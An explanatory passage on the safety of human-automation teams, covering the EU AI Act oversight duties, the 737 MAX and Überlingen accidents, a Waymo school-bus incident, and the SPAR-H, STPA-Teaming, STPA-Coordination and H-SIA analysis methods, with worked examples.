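Other measures in the paper include training, clearer displays and monitoring controllers for unusual patterns of acceptance. A controller who accepts 98% of recommendations may be following them blindly or may have good software, so it is more useful to measure how often the controller accepts recommendations that later turn out to be wrong. The method finds plausible errors but does not estimate how common they are, and the example involved no real controllers.

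### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under *Article 9* of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using a system as intended. They must also evaluate the risks under "conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse" and take account of data collected after the system goes on sale. *Recital 65*, which explains these duties, describes such misuse as the result of "readily predictable human behaviour".

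In the Act, misuse means using a system outside its intended purpose, which differs from Parasuraman and Riley's meaning. The Act's definition does not cover an operator who trusts a system too much while using it as intended, but Article 14, on human oversight, addresses this problem. It requires that the people who oversee the system be able to monitor it, detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too readily (SpringLex's *Article 14 Human oversight* reproduces the text). Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since participants in the coloured-dot experiments knew how reliable their aid was and still used it poorly.

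Article 9 also leaves a gap, because its duty to adopt risk management measures mentions the risks identified for intended use but not those of misuse. Article 14 partly closes this gap by requiring oversight to aim to reduce both kinds of risk.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them a few days before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Cars, aircraft and ships' equipment have their own EU safety laws. The Act affects them mainly indirectly, by obliging the EU to take its requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

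### Managing crew error in aircraft

Aircraft designers have an older, more specific duty. Since 2013, section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness standards for large aeroplanes has required equipment to help the crew manage errors "that can be reasonably expected in service", as far as practicable. Europe has a similar rule. The duty does not cover malicious or reckless acts, acts under threat, or errors of skill in flying by hand.

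The word "manage" implies that crews will make errors whatever the designers do. FAA guidance describes several ways to comply. A display can reveal an error so that the crew can correct it, a guard over a switch can discourage one, and software can block an error's effects, for example by rejecting an impossible altitude.

Excluding recklessness sets a limit that the AI Act leaves to interpretation. The exclusion is sensible for a certification rule, since no cockpit design can protect against a pilot who ignores every warning. It is less suitable for deciding what to analyse, because a shortcut that an operator takes to meet a target may look reckless after an accident even though it was predictable from the target.

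### Pilot response and the Boeing 737 MAX

Certification also depends on assumptions about what a crew will do when equipment fails. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings activated it repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

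Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would recognise the movement of the tail, counter it with the controls and, if necessary, cut power to the motor that moved it. Boeing therefore put the failure in a less severe hazard category.

In a 2019 safety recommendation report, the NTSB explained why the simulator tests of this assumption were too easy. Boeing moved the tail but did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement, so the test pilots had only one problem to identify. In the accidents, that reading also set off a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to find the important problem among several.

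The crews also had little time. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic.

Pilots could sometimes respond as Boeing expected. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew faced the same fault, cut power to the motor and landed safely, but one success does not show that most crews would manage it. The expected response was also not always enough. According to the preliminary investigation, the Ethiopian crew cut the power but then could not move the tail back by hand.

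Misreading a confusing failure is a foreseeable error, of the kind Reason calls a mistake. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider the combined effect of all the alerts a failure can produce. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event, so that safety depends less on pilots diagnosing a failure quickly.

### Estimating the probability of an error

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, cite estimates that human error accounts for 89% to 96% of ship collisions. These figures are little help to a designer, who needs to know which errors are likely and why. Human reliability analysis tries to answer both questions. The analyst breaks the task into steps, looks for possible failures in each step, judges the performance shaping factors and estimates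 a probability.

For example, the shuttle might stop near a bus and prompt a remote operator to confirm whether it is a school bus with its stop signals on. The operator has to notice the prompt, find the right camera image, recognise the bus and its signals, and press "yes" or "no".

Benali and Caleb-Solly (2024), in *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World*, describe a technique that uses five guide words to find possible errors: omission, commission, early, late and value. It is meant for errors by robots but suits people equally well. The operator might not answer, answer a question meant for someone else, answer before the signals come on, answer after the scene has changed, or give the wrong answer. In their analysis of user errors with a robot that fetches medicine, Benali and Caleb-Solly point out that users with memory loss or limited mobility may make unintended gestures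 or movements, so the analyst has to consider who will use the machine. For remotely operated ships, the review by Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, so these are good places to start the analysis.

SPAR-H is a method for the last two steps. Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published it in 2005. It divides a task into action and diagnosis, which means understanding the situation and deciding what to do. Under normal conditions, the probability of error is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for normal conditions.

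In this invented case, the scene is moderately complex, the bus's lights are small in the picture, and other vehicles are waiting for the operator. The other five factors are normal.

| | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Normal error probability | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Complexity | × 2 | × 1 |
| Interface | × 10 | × 1 |
| Stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Product of the multipliers | 40 | 2 |
| Adjusted error probability | 0.288 | 0.002 |

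Simple multiplication would give 0.4 for diagnosis. But when three or more factors are worse than normal, SPAR-H uses a correction that keeps the probability below 1. With N for the normal probability and F for the product of the multipliers, the formula is:

P = N × F / [N × (F − 1) + 1]

For diagnosis, this is 0.4/1.39 = 0.288. Adding the probability for action gives 0.29, or a wrong answer 29% of the time.

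That seems too high for a question that operators answer routinely, but the calculation is still useful for comparing improvements. A better picture is clearly the priority, because the total falls to 4.2% if it brings the interface up to normal, but only to 20% if the company relieves the stress instead.

The company might also ask a second operator to check the answer. Both operators would look at the same poor picture, so their errors are dependent. For high dependence, SPAR-H sets the second operator's error probability when the first is wrong at (1 + P)/2, which is 0.645 for P = 0.29. Both would then be wrong 0.29 × 0.645 = 19% of the time, compared with 0.29 × 0.29 = 8.4% if their errors were independent.

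The result depends on the analyst's ratings, which is a major weakness. If one analyst rates the interface poor and another rates it normal, their totals differ by a factor of seven. The probabilities and multipliers also come from a method for nuclear power plants, where trained crews follow detailed procedures. Nobody has shown that these values hold for operators who answer queries from autonomous cars.

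### Applying the factors to the machine

The IDAC (Information, Decision and Action in a Crew context) model describes how an error develops. Researchers designed it to simulate how control room crews respond to accidents. At the information stage, the operator notices the question and the bus's flashing lights. At the decision stage, they conclude that the bus is loading children, and at the action stage they answer. An operator who misses the lights can reason correctly and press the intended button but still give the wrong answer.

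SPAR-H assesses the conditions at a single point in time, whereas IDAC can simulate how they change. For example, a late alert increases time pressure, which may cause the operator to overlook the next alert. A recent extension also covers how team members divide tasks and correct each other's errors.

Correa-Jullian and colleagues propose describing an automated driving system with factors comparable to those for its remote operator.

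| Factor for the operator | Proposed counterpart for the driving system |
|---|---|
| Attention | How the system allocates its computing resources |
| Alertness and fatigue | Condition of the sensors and software, and available energy, memory and processing power |
| Experience and knowledge | Maturity: the data the system has been exposed to, its test results and the extent of its approved domain |
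| Bias | Bias from training data, algorithms or sensors |
| Skill | Quality of perception, decisions and vehicle control |
| Risk tolerance | Safety margins and confidence thresholds |

The main advantage is that the analyst can examine the operator and the autonomous system in similar detail and notice when one condition affects both. Heavy traffic, for instance, increases the vehicle's computing load and the number of requests to the operator.

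However, the comparison is misleading if it suggests that operators and vehicles fail in the same way. Tired operators make errors at different times, so a multiplier can describe their average performance. Vehicles with the same software are likely to make the same error in the same situation. Correa-Jullian and colleagues expect no individual differences within a fleet except those caused by maintenance and updates. They also provide no error probabilities. For now, the proposal is better suited to organising questions than to calculating risk.

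### Finding data for new jobs

The strongest objection to all these estimates is that data on remote operators are scarce. Correa-Jullian and colleagues acknowledge that validation is difficult because few projects collect data on remote supervision.

Simulators can supply some of the missing numbers. Researchers can show the same rare scene to a hundred operators, change one factor at a time and record every error. This would test whether a poor picture multiplies errors by ten. But participants expect emergencies, as the Leeds drivers did, so they are probably more alert than operators at work.

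Operating records show errors and response times under real conditions. To be useful, error counts need to be compared with the number of questions answered and broken down by type of question. If a company finds 20 errors in 10,000 answers, its overall error rate is 0.2%. But if 50 of those questions were about school buses and operators got five wrong, the error rate for school buses is 10%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%.

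An analyst can combine such a record with a calculated estimate. One simple way is to treat the 29% from SPAR-H as if it came from ten earlier questions, 2.9 of them answered wrongly. Adding the five errors in 50 gives 7.9/60, or about 13%. The analyst chooses ten based on how far they trust the calculated estimate, which affects the result less as real answers accumulate.

Records contain only the errors that somebody discovers. Airport security deals with this by inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images and counting how many the screeners find. A robotaxi company could similarly add recorded scenes whose correct answers are known to its operators' work, as long as no vehicle acts on the operators' responses to them.

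### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo vehicle stopped for an oncoming school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the vehicle then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the vehicle passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

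The report establishes that a remote assistant gave a wrong answer and that the vehicle then passed the bus. The answer very likely played a part, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the report does not establish what the vehicle would have done without an answer.

The report also does not explain why the agent answered "No". Pressing the wrong button would be a slip, and misreading the picture would be a mistake. It was daylight and the weather was clear, but the report does not describe what the agent saw. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the agent replied. If the agent saw them, they may have made it look as if the bus was not signalling, though this is speculation. A confirmation step might prevent a slip but would do little to prevent a mistake, because the agent would still believe the answer was right.

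Waymo blamed its software for other incidents, which led to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, according to its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The vehicles had a feature to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users, the software wrongly determined that some vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus were in its way, and they drove on. The recall report does not mention remote assistance, so there is no basis for attributing those incidents to it.

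Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The update stopped them from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus, but it could not have prevented a person from giving a wrong answer. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the violations had occurred after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry includes the causes of the later incidents.

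CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo's chief safety officer said the company's vehicles are safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be true, since people drove five of the six vehicles that passed a school bus on 12 January, but checking it would require the number of violations per encounter for both groups. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and a district spokesperson said the company refused. A pause would have removed the hazard without anyone having to find its cause first.

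A wrong "yes" to the vehicle's question usually causes a short wait until the bus leaves, while a wrong "no" can send the vehicle past children crossing the road. The system should therefore require more evidence before accepting a "no". The vehicle could wait until its own cameras show that the stop arms have folded in, or until a second agent has looked at a different view of the bus. Waymo's vehicles can already reject an agent's suggestion, but on 12 January the vehicle drove on.

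## Failures of coordination between operator and machine

In the school bus incident in Austin, one person gave a wrong answer. An accident can also happen when two sensible commands conflict. In the best-known example, two aircraft collided after one crew obeyed an air traffic controller and the other obeyed a machine.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger plane flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The planes had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes, and an air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart.

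Both aircraft had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be closest. According to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, at these heights TCAS alerts the crew to the other aircraft about 48 seconds before that moment and issues an instruction to climb or descend at 35 seconds. The two units coordinate their instructions so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Unlike Auto GCAS, TCAS leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots.

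BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute from the aircraft's recorders and the radio traffic.

| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 s | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 s | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 s | The Tupolev crew starts to descend. At the same moment, TCAS tells them to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
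| 34 s | The Boeing's captain starts to descend |
| 33 s | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor in command replies that the air traffic controller is guiding them down |
| 29 s | The air traffic controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 s | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 s | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster, but they keep descending |
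| 0 s | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Each aircraft had descended 1,110 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed roughly that far below it, so the air traffic controller's instruction could still have prevented the collision. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, that would also have prevented it.

Both crews followed their training. The Tupolev's flight manual ranked air traffic control above TCAS, while the Boeing operator's manual required pilots to follow TCAS immediately. The TCAS manufacturer's guide was ambiguous, because it described the system as a backup to air traffic control but also instructed pilots to follow TCAS over a controller's instructions.

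The air traffic controller's actions are harder to defend, since the BFU lists his late reaction among the immediate causes. But he was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years, and he was also handling a delayed Airbus on another frequency. When he saw the Tupolev descending, he believed he had resolved the conflict and turned back to the Airbus, whose crew had already called him twice.

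### What the air traffic controller did not know

The two TCAS units sent their decisions to each other but not to the air traffic controller in Zurich, who could learn about them only if a crew told him by radio. The Tupolev crew acknowledged his second instruction without mentioning TCAS. The Boeing crew reported their descent 23 seconds after TCAS had ordered it, but its two pilots transmitted at once, which made the first part of the report incomprehensible. A call from the Airbus coincided with the rest.

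Other warnings failed to reach the Zurich controller. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar screen, and nothing on the screen showed that it was off. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert more than two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone. He could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required him to coordinate with Zurich first.

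### New rules for pilots

In October 2002 the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even when an air traffic controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, adopted stronger procedures in March 2003, which took effect on 27 November that year. The procedures stress the importance of following TCAS and never manoeuvring in the direction opposite to its advice.

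This rule settles the conflict without discussion, which is its main strength when only 35 seconds remain. But it does not inform the air traffic controller, who may still give a contrary instruction and distract the crew. In 2004 the BFU therefore also recommended developing a way to send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

The rule also depends on pilots obeying it. TCAS version 7.1, published in 2008, gives some protection when they do not. It can reverse its instructions in more situations where one aircraft follows the other up or down. It also uses the instruction "level off" in place of "adjust vertical speed", to which pilots had occasionally responded by manoeuvring the wrong way.

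### STPA step by step

Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for dangerous interactions of this kind before an accident. The method treats safety as a control problem, so they examine commands and feedback as well as broken parts. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of rental cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When ferries in Washington State carried these cars with their engines off, the device worked as designed and disabled them, so nobody could drive them ashore.

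The analysis has four steps. They are easy to follow using the Überlingen collision as an example, though they would have been much harder to follow before it happened.

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first lists the losses that the people concerned want to prevent, such as deaths or damaged aircraft, and then the hazards that could lead to them, preferably no more than seven to ten. In STPA, only states of the system itself count as hazards, because designers cannot control the surroundings. A drone flying too close to a crane would be a hazard, but the crane itself would not. For the two aircraft, the hazard is flying closer together than the minimum separation. Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint that aircraft must keep this separation. A second constraint is that if they don't, somebody or something must detect the violation and prevent a collision.

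The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what commands whom and what feedback comes back. The air traffic controller commands the crews by radio and gets feedback by radar and radio. TCAS commands the crews by voice and display, and the crews command the aircraft. The drawing would show no connection from TCAS to the air traffic controller, which should prompt the analyst to ask how the air traffic controller will find out what TCAS has ordered.

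**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give, withhold, mistime or prolong it, or to stop it too soon. Each answer names the person or machine in control, the command and the circumstances:

- The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend when the Boeing is about to descend.
- The air traffic controller gives no instruction when two aircraft are converging at the same height.
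- The air traffic controller gives the instruction too late to maintain the minimum separation.
- The Tupolev crew continues to descend after TCAS has told them to climb.

Finally, the analyst writes causal scenarios to explain why each unsafe control action might happen. For example, the air traffic controller might believe that the Boeing is staying level because he has no information to the contrary. The analyst also asks why a safe command might have no effect. TCAS gave the Tupolev crew a safe command, but their manual gave priority to the controller's instructions. Each scenario leads to a requirement, such as a single rule about which command to follow.

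*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes software that proposes plans for a fleet of drones, which an operator must approve. Approval is an unsafe control action if it comes so late that the plan no longer serves the mission. One possible cause is that the software updates its plan too often for the operator to finish reviewing it. A faster operator would help a little, but limiting how often the plan can change would help more.

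### STPA-Teaming

Ordinary STPA examines unsafe control actions one at a time. An analyst can include the other party's behaviour in the circumstances, as in the first bullet above, but only if they think of it. STPA-Teaming makes the search systematic by examining combinations of commands. It comes from *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supervised by Nancy Leveson. The analyst looks for four sources of trouble in how a team divides authority, all of which Überlingen can illustrate.

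- A gap exists when nobody is able and authorised to do what is needed. The air traffic controller in Karlsruhe had detected the conflict but was not supposed to warn the crews without first contacting Zurich.
- An overlap exists when two parties can command the same thing. The air traffic controller and TCAS both told the Tupolev crew how to change height.
- A transfer, or handover, can leave both parties or neither in charge. The Boeing's copilot handed the controls to the captain 12 seconds before the first TCAS alert and left his seat. This transfer worked, because the captain confirmed it at once.
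- A mismatch can exist when one party acts and another is responsible, which also creates monitoring work. A pilot under supervision was flying the Tupolev, while the instructor beside him was in command in the BFU's opinion. The operator's own documents named the other pilot as commander.

### Nine ways of working together

To find out why an unsafe combination might occur, the analyst considers nine ways that team members depend on each other, called "collaborative dynamics". The table illustrates them with the driverless shuttle from earlier sections.

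| Dynamic | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Having compatible pictures of the situation and of each other | Operator and shuttle agree that the object ahead is a box |
| Lateral coordination | Coordinating without one party commanding the other | Two shuttles settle which crosses a narrow bridge first |
| Mutually closing control loops | Supplying information or actions that the other party lacks | The operator watches a blind spot while the shuttle reverses |
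| Shared authority | Being able to give the same command | Operator and shuttle can both brake |
| Transfer of authority | Passing control to another party | The shuttle hands the steering to the operator |
| Dynamic authority | Changing what each party may do | The operator may steer only at walking pace |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Changing who commands whom | The shuttle normally obeys the operator but may refuse during an emergency stop |
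| Dynamic membership | Joining or leaving the team | A second operator takes over half the fleet |
| Dynamic connectivity | Gaining or losing communication links | The shuttle enters a tunnel |

A single event can involve several of the nine failures. For example, if the shuttle enters the tunnel while handing over the steering, the operator may believe that the transfer has failed while the shuttle registers it as successful.

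Kopeikin and colleagues looked for these dynamics in 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. Systems not yet in service tended to involve more of them than those already in use. The sample does not represent all aerospace systems, so it cannot show how common the dynamics are, but it suggests that designers are planning more complicated forms of teamwork than existing analyses had to handle.

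### Limiting the number of combinations

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parties and commands. Two parties can each give or withhold each of two commands, which makes 2⁴, or 16, combinations. The method also considers eight orders in which the parties might start and stop different commands. With five parties and four commands, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, combinations before the analyst considers timing.

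Kopeikin's algorithm therefore works with abstract groups of combinations and automates part of the search. According to Neogi and colleagues, the researchers also narrowed the analysis, discarded some combinations and ranked others by priority.

A small example shows how grouping helps. Suppose the shuttle is approaching an obstacle, and both the operator and the vehicle can command "brake" or "continue". If neither can give both commands at once, only nine of the 16 combinations remain:

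- Nobody gives a command (one combination).
- One or both command "brake", and nobody commands "continue" (three).
- One or both command "continue", and nobody commands "brake" (three).
- One commands "brake" and the other "continue" (two).

If braking is safe here, the analyst can set aside the three combinations in the second group. The three in the third group are all unsafe for the same reason, so one entry can cover them. That leaves four cases instead of 16: no command, only "continue", and the two conflicts.

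These shortcuts depend on assumptions that may be wrong. If an old "continue" command stays active after the operator presses "brake", the operator is in effect giving both commands, a combination the analyst has already ruled out. Braking is also unsafe in some places, such as on a railway crossing, so the analyst has to repeat the analysis for different circumstances.

### "Brake" and "continue"

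The next table shows the main combinations in several circumstances. The causes and remedies are suggestions, and an analyst would normally find several for each combination.

| Combination | Unsafe when | Possible cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both act: operator brakes, vehicle continues | A person is lying in the road | The vehicle has classified the person as a plastic bag and overrides the operator | "Brake" takes priority over "continue" |
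| Both act: vehicle brakes, operator says "continue" | A cyclist has just moved in front of the shuttle | The operator's picture is out of date | "Brake" takes priority over "continue" |
| Both brake | The shuttle would stop on a railway crossing | Both react to a warning light without checking where the shuttle will stop | The vehicle checks the stopping place and clears the crossing if it can no longer stop before it |
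| Neither acts | An obstacle is ahead and the shuttle is still rolling | The vehicle waits for an answer while the operator expects it to brake | The vehicle brakes if no answer arrives in time |
| Each acts at the wrong time: vehicle releases the brake too early, operator applies it too late | The shuttle is on a slope above a pedestrian crossing | The vehicle lets go when the operator accepts control, before the operator's first command arrives | The vehicle holds the brake until that command takes effect |
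| Operator says "continue" before the vehicle detects a second obstacle | The approval was for a harmless bag, but a child is behind it | The approval has no time limit and applies to whatever is ahead | An approval covers one object and expires after a short time |

In the fifth row, the operator and the vehicle may both have followed their instructions. The operator accepted control promptly, and the vehicle released it when the operator accepted. But if the operator's first brake command arrives two seconds later, neither is braking during those two seconds.

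Giving "brake" priority resembles the rule that pilots must follow TCAS. This kind of rule works well if one command is nearly always safer than the other. It fails on the railway crossing, where an operator who can see a train coming might need to tell a braking shuttle to continue. A designer could make an exception for crossings, but the shuttle would need a reliable way to recognise them.

### The case study with crewed and uncrewed aircraft

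Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on a system in which pilots of crewed aircraft share tasks with uncrewed aircraft, so their commands can combine in many ways. The thesis reports that the method found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

Neogi and colleagues attribute such findings to how the method links unsafe combinations to the nine dynamics. This refinement can expose combinations that a more abstract analysis would hide. The analyst can then investigate something specific, such as a transfer of authority or a lost link, instead of a general worry about poor teamwork.

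The algorithm can list combinations, but people still have to work out what could cause them. According to Neogi and colleagues, analysts currently use rules of thumb to find new causal scenarios. The researchers would like a standard model of a team that shows the relevant relationships explicitly.

This result is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of the method. A second analysis of any system is likely to find something new, because the analysts can build on the first and spend more time on the problem. A fairer test would give two teams the same system and the same number of hours, and let only one of them use STPA-Teaming.

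### STPA-Coordination

*Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) applies another extension, STPA-Coordination, to teams of people and autonomous machines. It uses a list of nine elements that coordination needs, including clear authority, communication, predictability and common understanding, whereas the nine items in STPA-Teaming are ways in which a team's members interact. With the shuttle, an analyst using STPA-Teaming would start with a combination such as "operator brakes, vehicle continues" and look for its causes. An analyst using STPA-Coordination would start by checking each element, for instance by asking whether the operator can predict how the vehicle will respond to "brake".

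STPA-Coordination seems easier to use on a system people already use, because an analyst can compare the method's elements with what actually happens. STPA-Teaming seems better suited to finding conflicts in a design that nobody has operated yet. The two could complement each other, since STPA-Teaming's list of combinations may miss a confusing display, and STPA-Coordination's list of elements may miss an unusual order of commands.

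*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA-Coordination to a training course for military drone operators in Norway. The course lasted five days, with a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and the rest spent flying. Trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between mission operator, who assigned tasks and watched the results, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries.

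The researchers used voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. They identified three main problems:

- Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, particularly when they had just switched jobs. This delayed some tasks.
- Alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed them, so they missed information or responded late.
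- They were unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether a drone would continue a task.

The drones' fallback procedures, by contrast, worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, but operators had difficulty understanding what the drones would do.

Stensrud and colleagues proposed clearer displays of task status and of who may give orders, along with more realistic training scenarios. These measures are sensible, but observers had already noticed coordination problems on the course, which was why the researchers chose the method. The analysis therefore shows that STPA-Coordination can organise known problems and turn them into design requirements, but it is weaker evidence that the method can find unnoticed ones.

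### How far to trust the methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation against older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios those methods found and many more. They say the additional scenarios often involved software or arose without anything failing. In some evaluations, they report, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. They also say STPA took much less time and money.

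These results are a good reason to use STPA if they hold generally. But Leveson is the leading developer of the method, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of citing the individual studies. The evidence for the extensions has a similar weakness. Kopeikin carried out the case study for his own method, and Neogi, whose paper describes it favourably, had worked with him and Leveson on its foundations. The Norwegian study is more independent because it applies a method that others developed. Developers' results can be sound, but developers know better than anyone how to make their method work, so comparative trials with other analysts are more informative.

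The analyst's knowledge matters even when software generates the combinations. In the shuttle example, someone who never thinks of a railway crossing will mark "both brake" as safe and remove it from the list. The analysis will then miss the accident, even though the software generated every combination of commands. Including operators, maintenance staff and people from outside the project would help, because they know different circumstances. Having two teams analyse the same system separately would also help, since a large difference between their lists would mean that the results depend heavily on who did the work.

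A method that finds more hazardous scenarios is not necessarily better. If one method finds 40 scenarios and another finds 100, the extra 60 might include the next accident, or they might be rare, harmless or variations on the first 40. Reviewing them also takes time that designers could spend fixing the most dangerous problems. Leveson and Thomas rank results by the seriousness of the losses, but they object to calculating the probability of software and human errors as if they were random failures. Their objection is reasonable for software, which tends to repeat its mistakes. But designers who cannot fix everything need some idea of how often each scenario will arise.

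Fewer accidents would be the most convincing evidence, but serious accidents are usually too rare for a quick comparison. A more practical test would be to store the list of scenarios before a system enters service and compare it with the incidents that follow. If 30 of the first 40 coordination incidents were on the list, that would show the method can predict real problems. Investigators could then check how many of the 30 happened because nobody had acted on the warning.

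On 31 January 2001, an air traffic controller in Tokyo confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued a command to climb, but the crew followed the controller, while a nearby DC-10 descended in response to its own TCAS. The pilots could see each other and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people. According to the FAA, Japanese investigators spent months preparing recommendations that crews should always follow TCAS. The investigators sent the recommendations to ICAO a few weeks after the same conflict between controller and TCAS commands led to a collision that killed 71 people at Überlingen.

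## Combining the parts in one risk analysis

STPA can show that an operator's "continue" and a vehicle's "brake" are dangerous together, but it can't estimate how often they will coincide or how much a better camera would help. To estimate these, an analyst has to put detection, resolution, machine failure and human error into one sequence and follow each hazard to its outcome.

### A ferry and two boats

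Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA) is a method for building such a sequence. Ramos, Thieme and colleagues developed it in *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2019) to analyse collisions between autonomous ships and other vessels. They wanted to cover ships whose degree of automation changes during a voyage, which existing methods handled poorly. H-SIA originally consisted of an event sequence diagram and a concurrent task analysis. *A generic approach to analysing failures in human – System interaction in autonomy* (2020) added fault trees.

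In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) applied H-SIA to a virtual version of the milliAmpere2, a small ferry built to carry passengers across a 100-metre canal in Trondheim, Norway. They assumed that the ferry could avoid one boat by itself, but that an operator in a control room ashore had to take over if two were on a collision course.

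In the scenario, the ferry detects the first boat 40 metres away and correctly slows to a stop to let it pass. Stopping puts the ferry in the path of a second boat, which will hit it unless the operator acts.

An event sequence diagram starts with an initiating event and branches wherever a later event could change the outcome. H-SIA provides a flowchart of questions about the ship's design, such as whether it raises an alarm, to help analysts include the relevant events in a logical order. For the ferry, the sequence is roughly this:

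1. One or two boats are on a collision course.
2. If there is one boat, the ferry detects and avoids it.
3. If there are two, the operator has to notice them, with or without an alarm.
4. The operator takes control adequately, inadequately or not at all.
5. The operator steers clear adequately, inadequately or not at all.

Each path ends in safety, a near miss or a collision. Cheng and colleagues use "near miss" in an unusual sense, for a trip that avoids a collision but leaves the ferry with a steering or control problem. The problem makes an accident more likely on the next trip, so counting the first trip as a success would be misleading.

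### Tasks that depend on each other

The event sequence diagram shows what can happen, and the concurrent task analysis shows what the operator and the ship must each do for a good outcome. Ramos and Thieme, in *Proceedings of the 1st International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety IWASS 2019* (2019), explain how to divide this work into small tasks. The analyst stops when each task consists only of gathering information, deciding or acting, and any connection with the other party's tasks is explicit. For example, the ship's task "detect the collision candidate" includes gathering data, processing it and applying the relevant rules.

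UCLA's *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety* describes some tasks that continue throughout the trip, such as monitoring the screens. It also describes interface tasks, which either need something from the other party or supply something to it, and trigger tasks, whose outcome determines whether another task follows.

These are the ferry operator's main tasks, slightly simplified:

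| Operator's task | What the ferry has to do | Possible human error |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the screens and detect danger | Send data | Does not look, or does not recognise the danger |
| Notice the alarm | Send the alarm | Misses it |
| Press the takeover button | Switch to manual control | Presses it too late |
| Assess the risk and choose a manoeuvre | Nothing new | Misjudges the situation or has no plan |
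| Steer with the joystick | Carry out the commands | Steers badly |

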